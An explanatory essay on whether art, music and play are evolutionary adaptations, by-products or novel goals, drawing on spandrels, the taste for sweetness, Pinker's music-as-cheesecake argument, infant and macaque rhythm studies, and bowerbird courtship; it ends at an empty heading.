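# Art, music and play: adaptations, by-products or new human goals

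## What would count as a new goal

Anthropologists have found art, music and play in nearly every society they have described. These activities take time and energy and sometimes cause injuries, yet none of them plainly helps anyone stay alive or raise children. This is a puzzle because natural selection (the process by which inherited traits become more common when their bearers leave more descendants) tends to gradually remove habits that use up time and energy without helping people survive or reproduce. Perhaps these activities do help, or once did, in some way that is hard to see, or perhaps people have come to want things that never contributed to their ancestors' reproductive success.

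### Adaptations and leftovers

An adaptation is a trait that spread because of its effect on survival or reproduction. Success is measured by fitness, which is how many copies of its genes an organism passes on, including through the help it gives to relatives. A by-product is a trait that exists only because it accompanies other traits that selection favoured. Buss, Haselton and colleagues (1998), in *Adaptations, Exaptations, and Spandrels*, give the whiteness of bones as an example. The calcium in bones makes them strong and also makes them white, but the whiteness itself presumably didn't help our ancestors reproduce. Other traits spread by chance.

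Biologists also call by-products spandrels, a word they took from a church. Gould and Lewontin (1979), in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, described the dome of St Mark's in Venice, which rests on rounded arches. Where two arches meet at right angles they leave a tapering triangular space, the spandrel. Mosaicists filled each of the four spaces with an evangelist and, in the narrow part beneath him, a man pouring water from a pitcher. The pictures fit so well that a visitor could take them for the reason the spaces exist. But anyone who sets a dome on rounded arches gets the spaces, evangelists or no evangelists. (The philosopher Daniel Dennett later objected that the builders had other ways to hold up a dome and chose this one for its looks, which would spoil the example but not the idea.)

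Gould and Lewontin thought that their fellow biologists kept mistaking a trait's present use for its origin, and that when one adaptive story failed they reached for another. Their most damaging example is David Barash's study of bluebirds. Barash put a stuffed male near two nests while the resident males were away, once before the eggs were laid and twice afterwards. The returning males attacked the dummy less each time and soon stopped attacking their own mates. Barash concluded that males guard against adultery while another male could still father their mates' offspring. Gould and Lewontin pointed out that the birds may simply have got used to the dummy, since Barash had never tested a male that first saw it after the eggs were laid. When another team ran a similar experiment on a related species, the males did not attack their mates at all, and that team then proposed a new adaptive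 story to cover both results. Biologists could easily make the same mistake about singing and painting, because it is easy to think of a plausible benefit for either.

Traits can also change function. In *Exaptation*, Gould and Vrba (1982) used that term for a feature that now helps its bearer but that selection did not build for its present role. In one common account of bird evolution, feathers first kept small animals warm, then helped them catch insects, and only later helped them fly. Darwin had noticed that the open seams in a young mammal's skull help the head pass through the birth canal, but that young birds and reptiles, which only have to climb out of a broken egg, have them too. So knowing that a trait began as a by-product tells us little about what happened to it later. Singing, for example, could have begun as a by-product of speech and later helped people win mates or allies.

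The main reply to Gould and Lewontin is that calling a trait a leftover explains nothing until someone says what it is left over from. Buss and colleagues make this reply to Gould's later claim that the fine arts, religion, reading and writing are all side effects of a large brain. They ask which adaptation produced the side effects and what then put them to use. They add that selection has to maintain a trait as well as build it, because mutations accumulate, other organs need the same energy, and a structure that no longer brings enough benefit for the energy it uses decays over the generations. An elaborate trait that everybody has and that takes a lot of energy therefore needs explaining even if it began as an accident.

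This reply is strong for inherited capacities but weaker for the activities themselves. Reading is intricate and takes years to learn, but it is far too recent for natural selection to have shaped it. People invented it using brains they already had. Similarly, a symphony is intricate because a composer made it so, but the capacity to make, hear and enjoy it calls for a biological explanation.

### What selection favoured and what people want

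"Why do people sing?" can be a question about how singing affected their ancestors' reproduction, or about the feelings, habits and parts of the brain that lead a living person to sing. Singers need not have the effect on reproduction in mind, even unconsciously.

Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, attribute much confusion to conflating what selection favours with what brains seek. Selection accumulates designs that propagate their own genes, and some of those designs are goal-seeking systems in brains, but gene propagation need not be the goal those systems seek. Their example is incest avoidance. Children who spend their first years in close contact tend to find one another sexually uninteresting later. Among foragers such children were often siblings, so the mechanism reduced inbreeding. In Israeli kibbutzim, communal settlements where unrelated children grew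 up together in small groups, the children also lost interest in one another, although nothing in their genes made them unsuitable partners. A researcher who assumed that people pursue fitness would look for a hidden advantage in avoiding childhood companions. On Tooby and Cosmides' account there need not be one, because an old mechanism was responding to unusual input.

They later described organisms as adaptation-executers, not fitness-maximizers. The idea comes from anthropology, but the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, now has a topic page on it called *Adaptation Executors*. For art and music, the idea is mostly a caution that a want's having no reference to fitness, or even working against it today, does not by itself show that the want is new. A violinist may play without thinking about grandchildren, but people also eat lunch without thinking about them.

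### The taste for sweetness

Biologists understand fairly well how the desire for sweetness tracked fitness and then stopped tracking it. Sugar in fruit and honey comes with energy, and *The Human Sweet Tooth*, a paper on the biology of liking sugar, adds that sweet things in nature are rarely poisonous. A forager who liked sweetness would therefore get calories without needing to know about them. Some of the Hadza of Tanzania still live mainly by hunting and gathering. *Oral health in transition*, a study of Hadza teeth and diet, reports that honey and bee larvae provide 11–15 per cent of the calories eaten in bush camps, and that wild plant foods, including berries, figs and baobab fruit, provide another 46–53 per cent. A liking that leads people to honey clearly leads them to food, although present-day foragers are not our ancestors and the honey figure includes larvae, which are not sweet.

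The liking is for the taste itself, which makes the taste a proxy goal. A proxy goal is something that a creature wants for its own sake and whose pursuit served the selection criterion in the conditions where the want arose.

Artificial sweeteners change those conditions. *Beyond Sugar*, a review of sweeteners, explains that they act on the same receptor as sugar, though at different sites. They provide little or no energy, yet people still drink diet cola, many of them because it lacks the calories that made sweetness worth liking. Sweetness is then a detached proxy, a proxy goal that no longer serves the criterion because conditions have changed. Sweet things can also be unsafe. Ethylene glycol, used as antifreeze, is both sweet and poisonous, and *The Human Sweet Tooth* attributes a large share of accidental poisoning deaths in dogs to it.

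Detachment comes in degrees. Ordinary sugar still provides energy in a rich country, but few people there are short of it. It is also unclear whether the want stays the same once the link has gone. *Do Nonnutritive Sweeteners Alter Appetite and Food Preferences in Children?* treats it as plausible that repeated exposure to sweetness without energy changes how rewarding food is, but the support comes largely from experimental and animal work, and the human evidence is limited.

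### Four possible answers

When someone enjoys drawing for its own sake, the want may be a working proxy, which arose because it promoted fitness and still does. It may be a detached proxy, like a diet cola drinker's taste for sweetness. It may be a by-product pleasure, where the activity happens to stimulate senses or feelings that selection shaped for other purposes. The best-known claim of this kind is the psychologist Steven Pinker's comparison of music to cheesecake. Or it may be a novel goal, which a person wants for its own sake, which selection never favoured, and which does not reduce to older drives. A drive here means any inner tendency to seek some kind of thing for its own sake, whatever its origin.

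A new goal has to meet three conditions. People must want the thing itself, not merely the money or company it brings. Natural selection must not have favored wanting it. And people must still want it when their older drives are satisfied or conflict with it, as when a painter goes hungry to buy paint.

None of the tests is decisive alone. People's motives are mixed, and they report them badly. It is hard to prove that selection played no part in a want, and usually the best anyone can do is show that the want is too recent, or too dependent on a particular upbringing, for selection to have produced it. Persistence is the hardest test to interpret, because it shows that a want is separate from the drive that has just been satisfied, but not that the want is new. A diner who has finished a large meal may still want pudding, even though the taste for sweetness is an old drive.

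A new drive is also different from a new object of an old drive. Tennis is recent, but Buss and colleagues suggest that people play it partly to make social connections, rise in a hierarchy and look good, which are old motives. To the extent that they are right, tennis is a new object of ancient drives. An essay on the website Read the Sequences, which is about human reasoning, makes a similar point with chocolate. Hunter-gatherers had no chocolate, but it appeals to taste buds adapted to apples and roast rabbit.

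Someone who still wanted to play tennis with no friends to make, nobody to beat and nobody watching might have a new drive. A determined sceptic could attribute the want to exercise, curiosity or the pleasure of skill, but if the list of old motives is long enough, nothing will ever count as new. Anyone who reduces a want to older drives should therefore name the drive and say what observation would count against that explanation.

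### Evidence that can decide

Schmitt and Pilcher (2004), in *Evaluating Evidence of Psychological Adaptation*, sort the evidence for a psychological adaptation into eight kinds, from evolutionary theory and laboratory psychology to genetics, medicine and fieldwork among foragers. They rate a case as minimal if it rests on one kind and exemplary if it draws on six or more. They also consider the quality of the studies, since one physiological study of a representative sample may be worth more than dozens of surveys of college students. Six sorts of evidence matter most for art, music and play, and the taste for sweetness illustrates what good evidence of each sort looks like.

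Universality, the usual starting point, does not distinguish adaptations from by-products. People everywhere have welcomed sugar when traders brought it, but everyone also has a navel, which is a by-product of the umbilical cord. Early development adds some evidence. According to *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Sweet Taste Liking and Related Traits*, a study of twins, human newborns respond to sweet tastes with positive facial expressions and sucking, before anyone could have taught them to. But a trait that is absent at birth may still be an adaptation, as walking and breasts are.

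The strongest evidence for a new goal is specialised machinery. For example, the main sweet receptor consists of two proteins, T1R2 and T1R3, and *Determinants of Sweetness Preference*, a review of human studies, names the gene for each. Tooby and Cosmides argue from probability that the more closely a mechanism's parts fit a problem that ancestors faced, the less likely the fit is to be accidental. A comparable finding for music would be a mechanism that hearing and speech do not already account for.

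Heritable variation, meaning differences between people that are partly due to their genes, allows selection to act on a trait but does not show that it has. Tooby and Cosmides point out that completed selection tends to remove such differences, because everyone ends up with the favoured gene. A strongly heritable gift for music is compatible with all four answers. Similarly, if musicians had more children than other people today, that would indicate what selection now favours, but not why musical capacities exist, which depends on their evolutionary past.

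Parallels in other species are useful because they are independent cases, and losing a trait can be as informative as gaining one. *Do Striped Hyenas Have a Sweet Tooth?* notes that several carnivores have lost the receptor for sweetness. That makes sense if selection preserves a taste only where it helps an animal find food.

All six sorts of evidence bear on whether something is an adaptation, but none directly shows that a goal is new. To argue that it is, researchers have to show that people want the thing strongly and lastingly and that no signs of selection for it have been found, though critics can always reply that nobody has looked hard enough.

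### Spurious and omitted goals

We can compare what any learner wants with what it was rewarded for. A spurious goal is something the learner values that there was no reason for the process or people shaping it to reward. An omitted goal is an intended goal that the learner does not value. Natural selection has no intentions, so fitness stands in for its aim. Humans clearly omit that goal, since they want food, sex and standing, but hardly anyone wants copies of their genes. Spurious goals, which would include any novel goal, are harder to find. The taste for sweetness is not spurious, even in someone who drinks diet cola, because ancestors who had it did better than those who lacked it. A by-product pleasure is a borderline case because selection favoured the drives behind it but never the activity itself. People's indifference to their gene count is not evidence that they have invented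 new things to want, because a creature could lack the intended goal and have only old proxies for it.

People who study AI care about the answer because developers, like evolution, shape their systems largely by rewarding behaviour and cannot write goals in directly. If some human goals are truly spurious, a trained system might also develop goals that nobody rewarded. Finding only proxies would suggest that designers could partly predict a system's goals from what they rewarded. Researchers disagree about whether evolution resembles training closely enough to support either conclusion.

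## Music as a pleasure with no function of its own

Steven Pinker claimed in his 1997 book *How the Mind Works* that music is a by-product, like the taste for cheesecake. He spent much of the book arguing that natural selection built the main faculties of the mind, and he used music as an exception. *Steve Pinker on the evolutionary significance of music* (2014), a blog post about an interview with him, reports that he expected the exception to show that he did not see adaptations everywhere. Instead it angered some musicians and scholars, who felt that a biological function would have vindicated music.

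### The cheesecake argument

*How much art can a brain take?* (1999), which Pinker adapted from the book, gives his reasoning about the arts in general. Brains contain circuits that produce pleasure when the senses pick up signs of things that were good for our ancestors. People are also intelligent enough to find out which sights, sounds and tastes trigger this pleasure, and to purify and concentrate them. They can therefore give themselves strong doses of pleasure even when the good thing is absent.

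Pinker's example is cheesecake. People evolved to enjoy sweet ripe fruit, the creaminess of fatty foods such as nuts and meat, and cool, clean water, but not cheesecake itself, which combines all three sensations in amounts that no forager would find. Pinker counts pornography as another pleasure technology and suggests that art may be a third.

The cheesecake comparison is slightly off for music, because cheesecake contains the sugar and fat that people evolved to like. A listener moved by a sobbing violin hears something like a person in distress when there is no such person, much as someone drinking diet cola tastes sweetness when there is no sugar.

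William James held a similar view before Pinker, writing in 1890 that the love of music was "a mere incidental peculiarity of the nervous system". Pinker's version is easier to test because he names the faculties that music is supposed to please. The neuroscientist Aniruddh Patel lists five of them in *Music, biological evolution, and the brain* (2010).

On Pinker's account, one of the mental abilities that make music pleasurable is language. Speech has melody and rhythm that help listeners understand it, so the brain rewards people for attending to these patterns, and tunes have similar ones. Another is auditory scene analysis, the sorting of a mixture of sounds into its sources. All the sounds in a room reach the ear as a single combined wave, and the brain has to work out which parts belong together. *The origins of music in auditory scene analysis* (Trainor, 2015) describes one of the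 cues it uses. A voice whose lowest frequency is 100 hertz (vibrations per second) also contains 200, 300 and 400 hertz and so on, so the brain tends to attribute whole-number multiples of the same frequency to one source. Music is full of sounds built this way, and Pinker's view is that people get pleasure from analysing them.

Emotional calls, such as crying, would explain why some patterns of pitch and rhythm move us. The faculty for choosing a habitat would explain why we respond to sounds that once meant safety or danger, such as wind, thunder and growling. Motor control would explain dancing, since walking, running and digging are all rhythmic, and the brain rewards rhythmic movement. Pinker also allowed that the love of music might be an accident of how the brain packs together its circuits for hearing, emotion, language and movement.

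If he is right, every part of musicality (the capacities needed to perceive, make and enjoy music) should belong to some other faculty or come from learning. Music should also be widespread, because everyone has those faculties, and babies should respond to it as soon as the faculties start working. But both would also be true if music were an adaptation, so confirming them proves little. A more informative finding would be an ability that music needs, that people develop without teaching, and that nothing else explains.

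### Songs around the world

*Universality and diversity in human song* (Mehr, Singh and colleagues, 2019) was the most systematic attempt to find out what music has in common across cultures. Pinker was one of the team. They searched a database of anthropologists' reports on 315 societies and found descriptions of music in 309, then found descriptions for the other six in documents outside the database. They also studied 60 societies more closely, choosing one from each of 60 cultural groupings so that the sample covered the world and the cases were mostly independent. They collected 4,709 descriptions of singing from these societies, all of which had songs with words.

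The occasions for singing differed mainly in how formal, lively and religious they were, although these three dimensions accounted for only about 27 per cent of the variation in the descriptions. On each dimension, the variance within a typical society was about six times the variance between societies. Every society therefore seems to have solemn and casual songs, as well as rousing and quiet ones. Particular kinds of song may be less universal, since the Northern Aché of Paraguay reportedly do not dance, and do not sing to their infants.

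The team also gathered 118 field recordings of dance songs, lullabies, healing songs and love songs from 86 societies, and asked 29,357 website visitors to guess which kind they were hearing. They were right 42 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for random guessing. They did best on dance songs, at 54 per cent, and barely beat chance on love songs, at 26 per cent. Musical skill made almost no difference. Internet users have presumably heard a lot of the same commercial music, which could have helped them, but visitors who had never listened to traditional music did about as well as the rest.

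Mehr and colleagues attribute these regularities to faculties that everybody has, and their list is close to Pinker's. They add that these faculties may work alongside others that evolved specifically for music. Their results are consistent with explanations that include such music-specific faculties and with those that don't.

Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from music's universality. *Musicality in human vocal communication*, a review of work on music and the voice, argues that it makes a purely cultural origin hard to defend. Patel offers fire as a counterexample. People in every culture control fire, and have since far back in prehistory, but few would argue that natural selection gave us an instinct for making it. People everywhere wanted cooked food, warmth and light, and fire provided them. Pinker can explain music's universality in much the same way, because people everywhere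 already liked its ingredients.

### A minimum age

Archaeologists have found bone flutes from about 40,000 years ago, but music could be much older, because singing leaves no remains. In 2026 researchers used genetics to set an older minimum age. The first split among living human populations happened about 135,000 years ago, when the ancestors of the Khoisan peoples of southern Africa separated from everyone else's ancestors. Descendants of both groups use distinct pitches, arrange them in scales and move together to a beat. If musicality had arisen after the split, we would expect some populations to lack it, but nobody has found one that does, so it was probably in place by then.

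The date of 135,000 years is only a lower limit, and it holds only if both branches inherited their musicality rather than developing it separately. It also does not show what the capacities were originally for. People from every population can learn to read, so by the same reasoning the capacities that reading requires are at least 135,000 years old, although writing is only about 6,000 years old. Pinker can accept the date because his account requires the faculties that music draws on to be old.

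### Infants

*Development of auditory and spontaneous movement responses to music* (Nguyen, Bigand and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 79 infants aged 3, 6 or 12 months. The researchers played them instrumental versions of two children's songs, one Hungarian and one Spanish, and scrambled versions with the same range of pitches in a different order and irregular gaps between the notes. They recorded the infants' brain responses with electrodes on the scalp and used software to track their movements on video.

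At all three ages, the infants' brains responded more strongly to notes in the real songs than in the scrambled ones. Only the 12-month-olds moved more to the real songs, mostly by rocking, swaying and making clapping-like movements. The younger infants' movements had a fainter connection with the music, in that changes in its loudness predicted how fast they moved about a fifth of a second later. No age group moved in time with the beat.

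Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the difference in babies' early brain responses to songs and scrambled songs may come from general auditory prediction, in which the brain uses regularities in what it has heard to anticipate the next sound. Scrambling a song also makes it unpredictable, so the difference is not clear evidence that babies are born prepared for music. Showing a response to music in particular would require a comparison sound that was just as regular but not musical.

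Three-month-olds have also had time to get used to songs. Newborns have had less, and the music cognition researcher Henkjan Honing and his colleagues have found that newborns can already detect a beat. But *Where do music and musicality come from?* (2026), a University of Amsterdam article about his work, mentions that babies recognise melodies they heard in the womb, so even newborns have some experience of music.

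### Brains that separate music from other things

Honing (2025), in *Musical Animals*, points out that some patients with severe aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage, keep their musical abilities. If music were simply a by-product of language, these patients should have lost both. People with congenital amusia have trouble perceiving music from birth but can have normal language. Honing also cites the discovery of a population of nerve cells in the auditory cortex, the part of the brain that processes sound, that responds selectively to song.

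These findings count against the view that music comes from language alone, which is close to what Pinker argued in the 2014 interview. They count less against his original list, because most of the faculties on it have nothing to do with language.

Specialised brain tissue is also weaker evidence of adaptation than it seems. As Patel notes, literate people have brain regions that specialise in recognising written characters, and some reading disorders are partly genetic, but selection has had no time to shape brains for reading. Practice can evidently make part of the brain specialise in a skill that people invented. A region that responds to song could have developed the same way in people who had heard songs all their lives.

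Tonality is a more difficult case. Listeners hear some notes of a scale as stable and others as tense, and they expect the tense ones to lead to another note. Speech has nothing like this, and brain damage can impair the sense of tonality while sparing language. Yet brain recordings of healthy people suggest that following harmony and following grammar use some of the same areas. Patel reconciles the two findings by proposing that the brain stores knowledge of chords and words separately but uses the same limited resources to fit either into a sequence. If so, an injury could destroy learned knowledge of harmony while sparing language, which could be mistaken for evidence of an inborn music faculty.

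Some people perceive music normally but get little or no pleasure from it, though they enjoy other things, such as food or winning money. Psychologists call this specific musical anhedonia. In brain scans, their reward regions respond normally when they win a gamble but weakly when they listen to music. Activity in those regions also follows activity in the auditory cortex less closely than it does in other people.

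The enjoyment of music seems to depend on a connection between hearing and reward, which can be weak even when both work well. This counts against the view that music pleases people simply because they have a working reward system, but not much against Pinker's view, since the connection might have evolved to make voices and other useful sounds rewarding.

### Keeping a beat

Moving in time to music may be the best candidate for an ability that exists for music. People in every culture do it without being taught, and ordinary speech has no regular beat to practise on. Dogs and cats have lived with human music for thousands of years and show no sign of moving in time to it.

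Patel proposed that the ability to move in time with a beat began as a by-product of vocal learning, the capacity to learn new sounds by imitation, which requires close links between hearing and movement. Humans and parrots both learn sounds this way. In one experiment, researchers played a cockatoo a song at speeds up to a fifth slower or faster than the original, and it bobbed its head in time at several of these speeds, though only in bouts. Parrots are not known to do this in the wild, so a brain can have the ability without any selection for it. Monkeys do not learn sounds by imitation, and macaques failed to tap in time with a metronome after more than a year of training.

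Rajendran, Prado and colleagues (2025), in *Monkeys have rhythm*, then reported that two macaques could tap to the beat of real music, which would mean that vocal learning is not necessary for keeping a beat. The monkeys had already trained with a metronome and worked for juice. According to Nautilus' *These monkeys hint at an evolutionary musical mystery*, the experimenters shifted the music by half a beat in one experiment and scrambled the songs in another. The team also let the monkeys tap freely, and concluded that they spontaneously followed the beat when they could have used other strategies. It tested 18 people on the same tasks, and now thinks of beat-keeping as a continuum that includes many species.

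*Data show that macaques do not synchronize to a beat* (McBride, Ozaki and colleagues, 2026) disputes this reading of the data. A monkey can tap at the speed of a song without tapping on the beat, just as two runners can keep the same pace without their feet landing together. The newsletter Anthropology.net, in *Monkeys Have Rhythm, a Study Said. The Data Disagrees* (2026), explains the objection in terms of phase, the position of a tap within the cycle from one beat to the next. A tap on the beat has a phase of 0 degrees. According to the rebuttal, neither macaque tapped close to 0 degrees, and neither changed its phase as it should have when the experimenters shifted the beat by half a cycle.

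The rebuttal is persuasive on this point, so the macaques have shown that they can match a tempo but not that they can find a beat. The University of Amsterdam's *Rhesus monkeys sense isochrony in rhythm but not the beat* (2018) describes an earlier experiment that fits this conclusion. Monkeys' brains registered whether sounds were evenly spaced, but Honing and his colleagues found no sign that they picked out a beat. Honing is not a neutral party, since he also co-wrote the rebuttal. However, he and Hugo Merchant, one of the macaque experimenters, have argued that the ability developed gradually among primates and is not all or nothing.

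For the question of goals, the macaques' juice reward matters more than the phase of their taps, because people tap their feet without any reward. Honing, Fitch and colleagues (2025), in *No progress since Darwin and Spencer?*, make a related point in reply to critics who had compared a tapping monkey to a monkey on a bicycle. Humans need training to ride a bicycle, but they start moving to music spontaneously, often before they can talk. Teaching a macaque to find the beat, even if it were possible, would not show that macaques like doing it.

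### Inventions that change their inventors

In 2010 Patel agreed with Pinker that people invented music, but objected to his statement that "as far as biological cause and effect are concerned, music is useless". The statement could mean that music did not help our ancestors to reproduce, or that it has no lasting effect on anyone's brain, and Pinker did not say which he meant. Patel thinks music does have lasting effects. He calls it a transformative technology of the mind, an invention that, like reading, can change other abilities, such as language and attention, in people who learn it. In one experiment he cites, a psychologist randomly assigned six-year-olds to keyboard, singing or drama lessons, or to no lessons. The children who studied music gained slightly more in IQ than the others, although researchers still argue about how far music lessons help with anything besides music.

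Such effects would not explain why people want music, since people do not sing to improve their attention. Patel does not claim otherwise, and thinks music attracts people because it is emotionally powerful and helps with ritual and memory.

An invention can also change the bodies of its inventors' descendants. Patel mentions the anthropologist Richard Wrangham, who argues that cooking with fire made food easier to digest, so the human gut shrank over many generations and left more energy for the brain.

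Trainor thinks something similar may have happened with music. She lists the abilities that music requires and sets aside each one that has another explanation, such as pitch perception. If an experimenter removes the lowest frequency from a sound made up of 100, 200, 300 and 400 hertz, listeners still hear a pitch of 100 hertz, because the brain works it out from the spacing of the other frequencies. Many other species do this too, so it can hardly have evolved for music. Trainor concludes that the pitches and rhythms of music largely came to fit the auditory system, not the other way round.

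The two candidates left on her list are the strong connection between hearing and movement that lets people keep a beat, and the pathways by which music reaches the brain's reward centres. Selection might have strengthened both once people were already making music. She compares this to the way selection lengthened and stiffened wing and tail feathers after feathers turned out to help with flight.

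Patel has moved in the same direction. In 2010 he held that selection had not modified the human brain for music at all, but his *Vocal learning as a preadaptation for the evolution of human beat perception* (2021) proposes that vocal learning gave our ancestors a sporadic ability to follow a beat, and that cultural and genetic changes that influenced each other later turned this ability into a true adaptation.

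If different parts of musicality have such different histories, it may be a mistake to ask whether music as a whole is an adaptation. Honing recommends studying the components separately and comparing them across cultures and species. Some, such as the perception of pitch, may be ancient and common to many animals, while others may have developed further in humans. This approach seems right, but the desire for music is then a component that needs its own explanation. Finding out what a baby or a monkey can hear is easier than finding out what it enjoys, and most of the evidence so far is about hearing.

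### Old wants and a new object

If Pinker is right, someone who wants to hear a song wants it for its own sake, and selection never favoured that desire. It is harder to say whether the desire reduces to older drives.

One reason for doubt is that hardly anyone seeks out the ingredients of music on their own. People don't usually choose to listen to speech in languages they can't understand, or to sounds whose frequencies are whole-number multiples of one another. The brain rewards them for noticing such things while they are busy with something else, and these small rewards became something to pursue only through music. A person who wants to hear a particular song also won't accept a conversation and a brisk walk as a substitute.

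Someone who craves cheesecake will not be satisfied with a plum, a handful of nuts and a glass of water, yet few people would say that this person has a new drive. The craving is a learned preference for one way of satisfying several old likings at once. On Pinker's account, the love of music is likewise a set of old wants with a new object. Pinker also observes that people use their taste in the arts to display money, education and status, which adds other old wants to the love of music.

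If Trainor's suggestion is correct, people may have a drive that their distant ancestors lacked. It still would not be a novel goal in the strict sense, because selection would have favoured it, making it a proxy goal like the taste for sweetness. Patel describes a proposal of this kind by Sebastian Kirschner and Michael Tomasello, in which music began as an invention that held groups together and selection then favoured people with an inborn inclination towards it. Darwin's theory that music began in courtship would also make the desire for music a proxy goal.

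Pinker's reduction is difficult to refute. Drumming may have no melody, some chants have no steady beat, and electronic music need not sound like a voice, but he can explain the appeal of all three by citing any of five faculties or an accident. It would help to know whether people with musical anhedonia enjoy the things that he says make music pleasurable. If they enjoy expressive voices, natural sounds and rhythmic movement as much as other people do, but feel nothing when they hear a song, then the pleasure of music must involve something missing from Pinker's list.

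## Courtship display in bowerbirds, musicians and artists

Male bowerbirds, which live in Australia and New Guinea, make things that look a lot like art, and biologists know that their purpose is to attract mates. In most species the male builds a bower, a structure of sticks on the ground, decorates the space around it, and calls and dances there when a female visits. He doesn't live in the bower, and the female raises the young alone in a nest she builds in a tree. Charles Darwin thought that human music also began as courtship, and bowerbirds are the obvious example of how courtship could give rise to a desire to make and enjoy art and music.

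### What females choose

The best-studied species is the satin bowerbird of eastern Australia, whose males collect blue objects. The biologist Gerald Borgia and his team put a camera at each bower, and an infrared device started it whenever a bird entered. Satin bowerbirds mate inside the bower, so the cameras recorded nearly all of each male's matings.

According to Borgia Lab's *Sexual Selection in Bowerbirds*, most females visit several males, mate with one, and return to him in later years if he was a good mate. One male may mate with 25 females in a season, while others mate with none. Females prefer well-built bowers with plenty of the right decorations, and males that call and dance well. Larned (2012) found that males mated more often if more of the bower platform was in sunlight when most females visited. Males also wreck each other's bowers and steal decorations, so a bower in good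 order presumably shows that its owner can defend it.

A female can learn something about a male's health from his bower. Doucet and Montgomerie (2003), in *Multiple sexual ornaments in satin bowerbirds*, found that bower quality predicted a male's size and the number of parasites on his body, while his ultraviolet plumage predicted infection with blood parasites. Borgia and Wingfield (1991), in *Hormonal Correlates of Bower Decoration and Sexual Display in the Satin Bowerbird*, found that among 14 bower owners, males with more testosterone had more decorations (a correlation of 0.64) and more matings (0.47), though testosterone explained less than half of the variation in matings.

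A female may also learn how clever a male is. In *Male satin bowerbird problem-solving ability predicts mating success* (2009), Jason Keagy and his colleagues used the birds' dislike of red to test males. According to *Discover* magazine, they put three red objects in a male's bower under a clear plastic cover, which he had to take off to remove them. Some males needed only 20 seconds, and a few never managed it. In another test, the team fixed a red object in place, so the male could only cover it with leaves and twigs. The males that solved these problems fastest also mated most. *Sexual Selection as a Driver of Shared Neural and Reproductive Mechanisms* points out that this is only a correlation, that it rests on a few tasks, and that the team counted matings, not offspring.

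None of this explains how bowers began, because the first few sticks would have shown very little about the male who laid them. Borgia's group thinks that bowers originally protected females. Males sometimes force copulation on females they catch on the ground, and a bower obstructs the male, giving the female time to leave. Archbold's bowerbird, which has stopped building bowers, supports the idea. Its males court with their bodies pressed to the ground, so they cannot seize a female from above. Females that liked bowers would have been safer while they compared males, and would only later have started to judge how well the bowers were built.

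### Displays that are expensive to fake

A sickly male would gain as much as a healthy one from a splendid bower, so females need some reason to trust what they see. The biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed in 1975 that displays are trustworthy because they are a handicap. Many other biologists did not believe this could work until 1990, when Alan Grafen showed mathematically that it could, provided that the same display harms a low-quality male more than a high-quality one.

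Suppose that a male who survives to the breeding season fathers two young if he doesn't display and three if he does. A strong male has a 90 per cent chance of surviving without the display and an 80 per cent chance with it. He fathers an average of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 young if he doesn't display and 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 if he does, so he does better to display. A weak male has less energy to spare, so displaying cuts his chance of survival from 80 to 40 per cent. He fathers an average of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 young without the display and 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 with it, so he does better not to display. Females can therefore take the display as a sign of strength.

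Displaying distinguishes strong males from weak ones only because it lowers a weak male's survival more. If it lowered the weak male's survival by only ten percentage points, as it does the strong male's, he would average 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 young by displaying. Every male would then display, and females could not use the display to tell which males were strong.

Borgia doubts that bowers are a heavy burden on the males that build them. Successful males hold their position for up to six years, and the males that displayed most had less corticosterone, a stress hormone, in their blood. This is weaker evidence against Zahavi than it may appear, because his theory requires that a weak male would lose a lot by cheating, and the strong male in the example doesn't lose much either.

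Borgia and Wingfield describe an experiment that comes close to making males cheat, in which researchers implanted testosterone in young males. The young males built and displayed more and grew adult plumage early, but their displays were uncoordinated, and bower owners did not tolerate the young males. Males normally get their adult plumage at seven, after years of practising, often by courting one another. They also have to learn restraint. Spezie, Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Receiver response to high-intensity courtship differs with courter status in spotted bowerbirds*, explain that female spotted bowerbirds prefer intense displays but may be frightened by very aggressive ones. A bowerbird's display may therefore be honest mainly because, like playing the violin, it takes years to learn.

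### Tastes that spread by inheritance

If females choose displays that only healthy males can produce, their taste is useful to them. Ronald Fisher, a British statistician and geneticist, saw that a taste could also spread without being useful. In *Duck Sex, Aesthetic Evolution, and the Origin of Beauty*, Prum (2014) illustrates this with a species in which some females like red tails and others like blue ones. Females who like red mate with red-tailed males, and their offspring tend to inherit both the red tail and the liking for it. After some generations, the genes for the ornament and the genes for the taste occur together. Anything that makes red tails more common will then also make the taste for them more common.

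Russell Lande put this into two equations in 1981. Let *z* be the average size of the males' ornament and *y* the average strength of the females' preference for it. In one generation they change by

Δ*z* = ½*Gβ*

Δ*y* = ½*Bβ*

Here *β* is the strength of selection on the ornament, combining its effects on mating and survival. *G* is the genetic variance of the ornament, or how much males differ in it because of their genes. *B* is the genetic covariance, which measures how strongly the genes for a large ornament are associated with the genes for liking one. The half appears because selection acts on the ornament only in males, who are half of the parents.

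The second equation has no term for any advantage or disadvantage of the preference, because Lande assumed that females raise the same number of young whichever male they choose. The preference changes only because selection acts on the ornament and the two share genes, so it would not change if *B* were zero. If *G* is 0.4, *B* is 0.1 and *β* is 0.5, the ornament grows by 0.1 in a generation and the preference by 0.025.

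For any given preference, there is an ornament size at which the extra matings exactly offset the lower chance of survival. At that size, *β* is zero and the ornament and preference stop changing. But as the ornament grows towards this stopping point, the preference grows too, which moves the point further away. If *B* is small compared with *G*, the ornament still reaches it. If *B* is large enough, the stopping point moves away faster than the ornament grows. In this process, called Fisher's runaway, the ornament and preference grow faster and faster until something outside the equations stops them, such as predators or a shortage of genetic variation. Even without a runaway, there are many possible stopping points, so two separated populations can end up with different ornaments and tastes although neither ornament is better for survival.

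A taste produced in this way is difficult to classify. The ornament gives the female no direct benefit and is no guide to the male's health, so the taste for it differs from the taste for sweetness. But while the ornament is spreading, a female who picks a showy male gains by having showy sons, whom other females will pick. The taste is then a proxy for having popular sons, and their popularity depends entirely on other females having the same taste. It is closer to a novel goal than a taste that tracks food or health, but selection still helped spread it.

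### Arbitrary beauty and its critics

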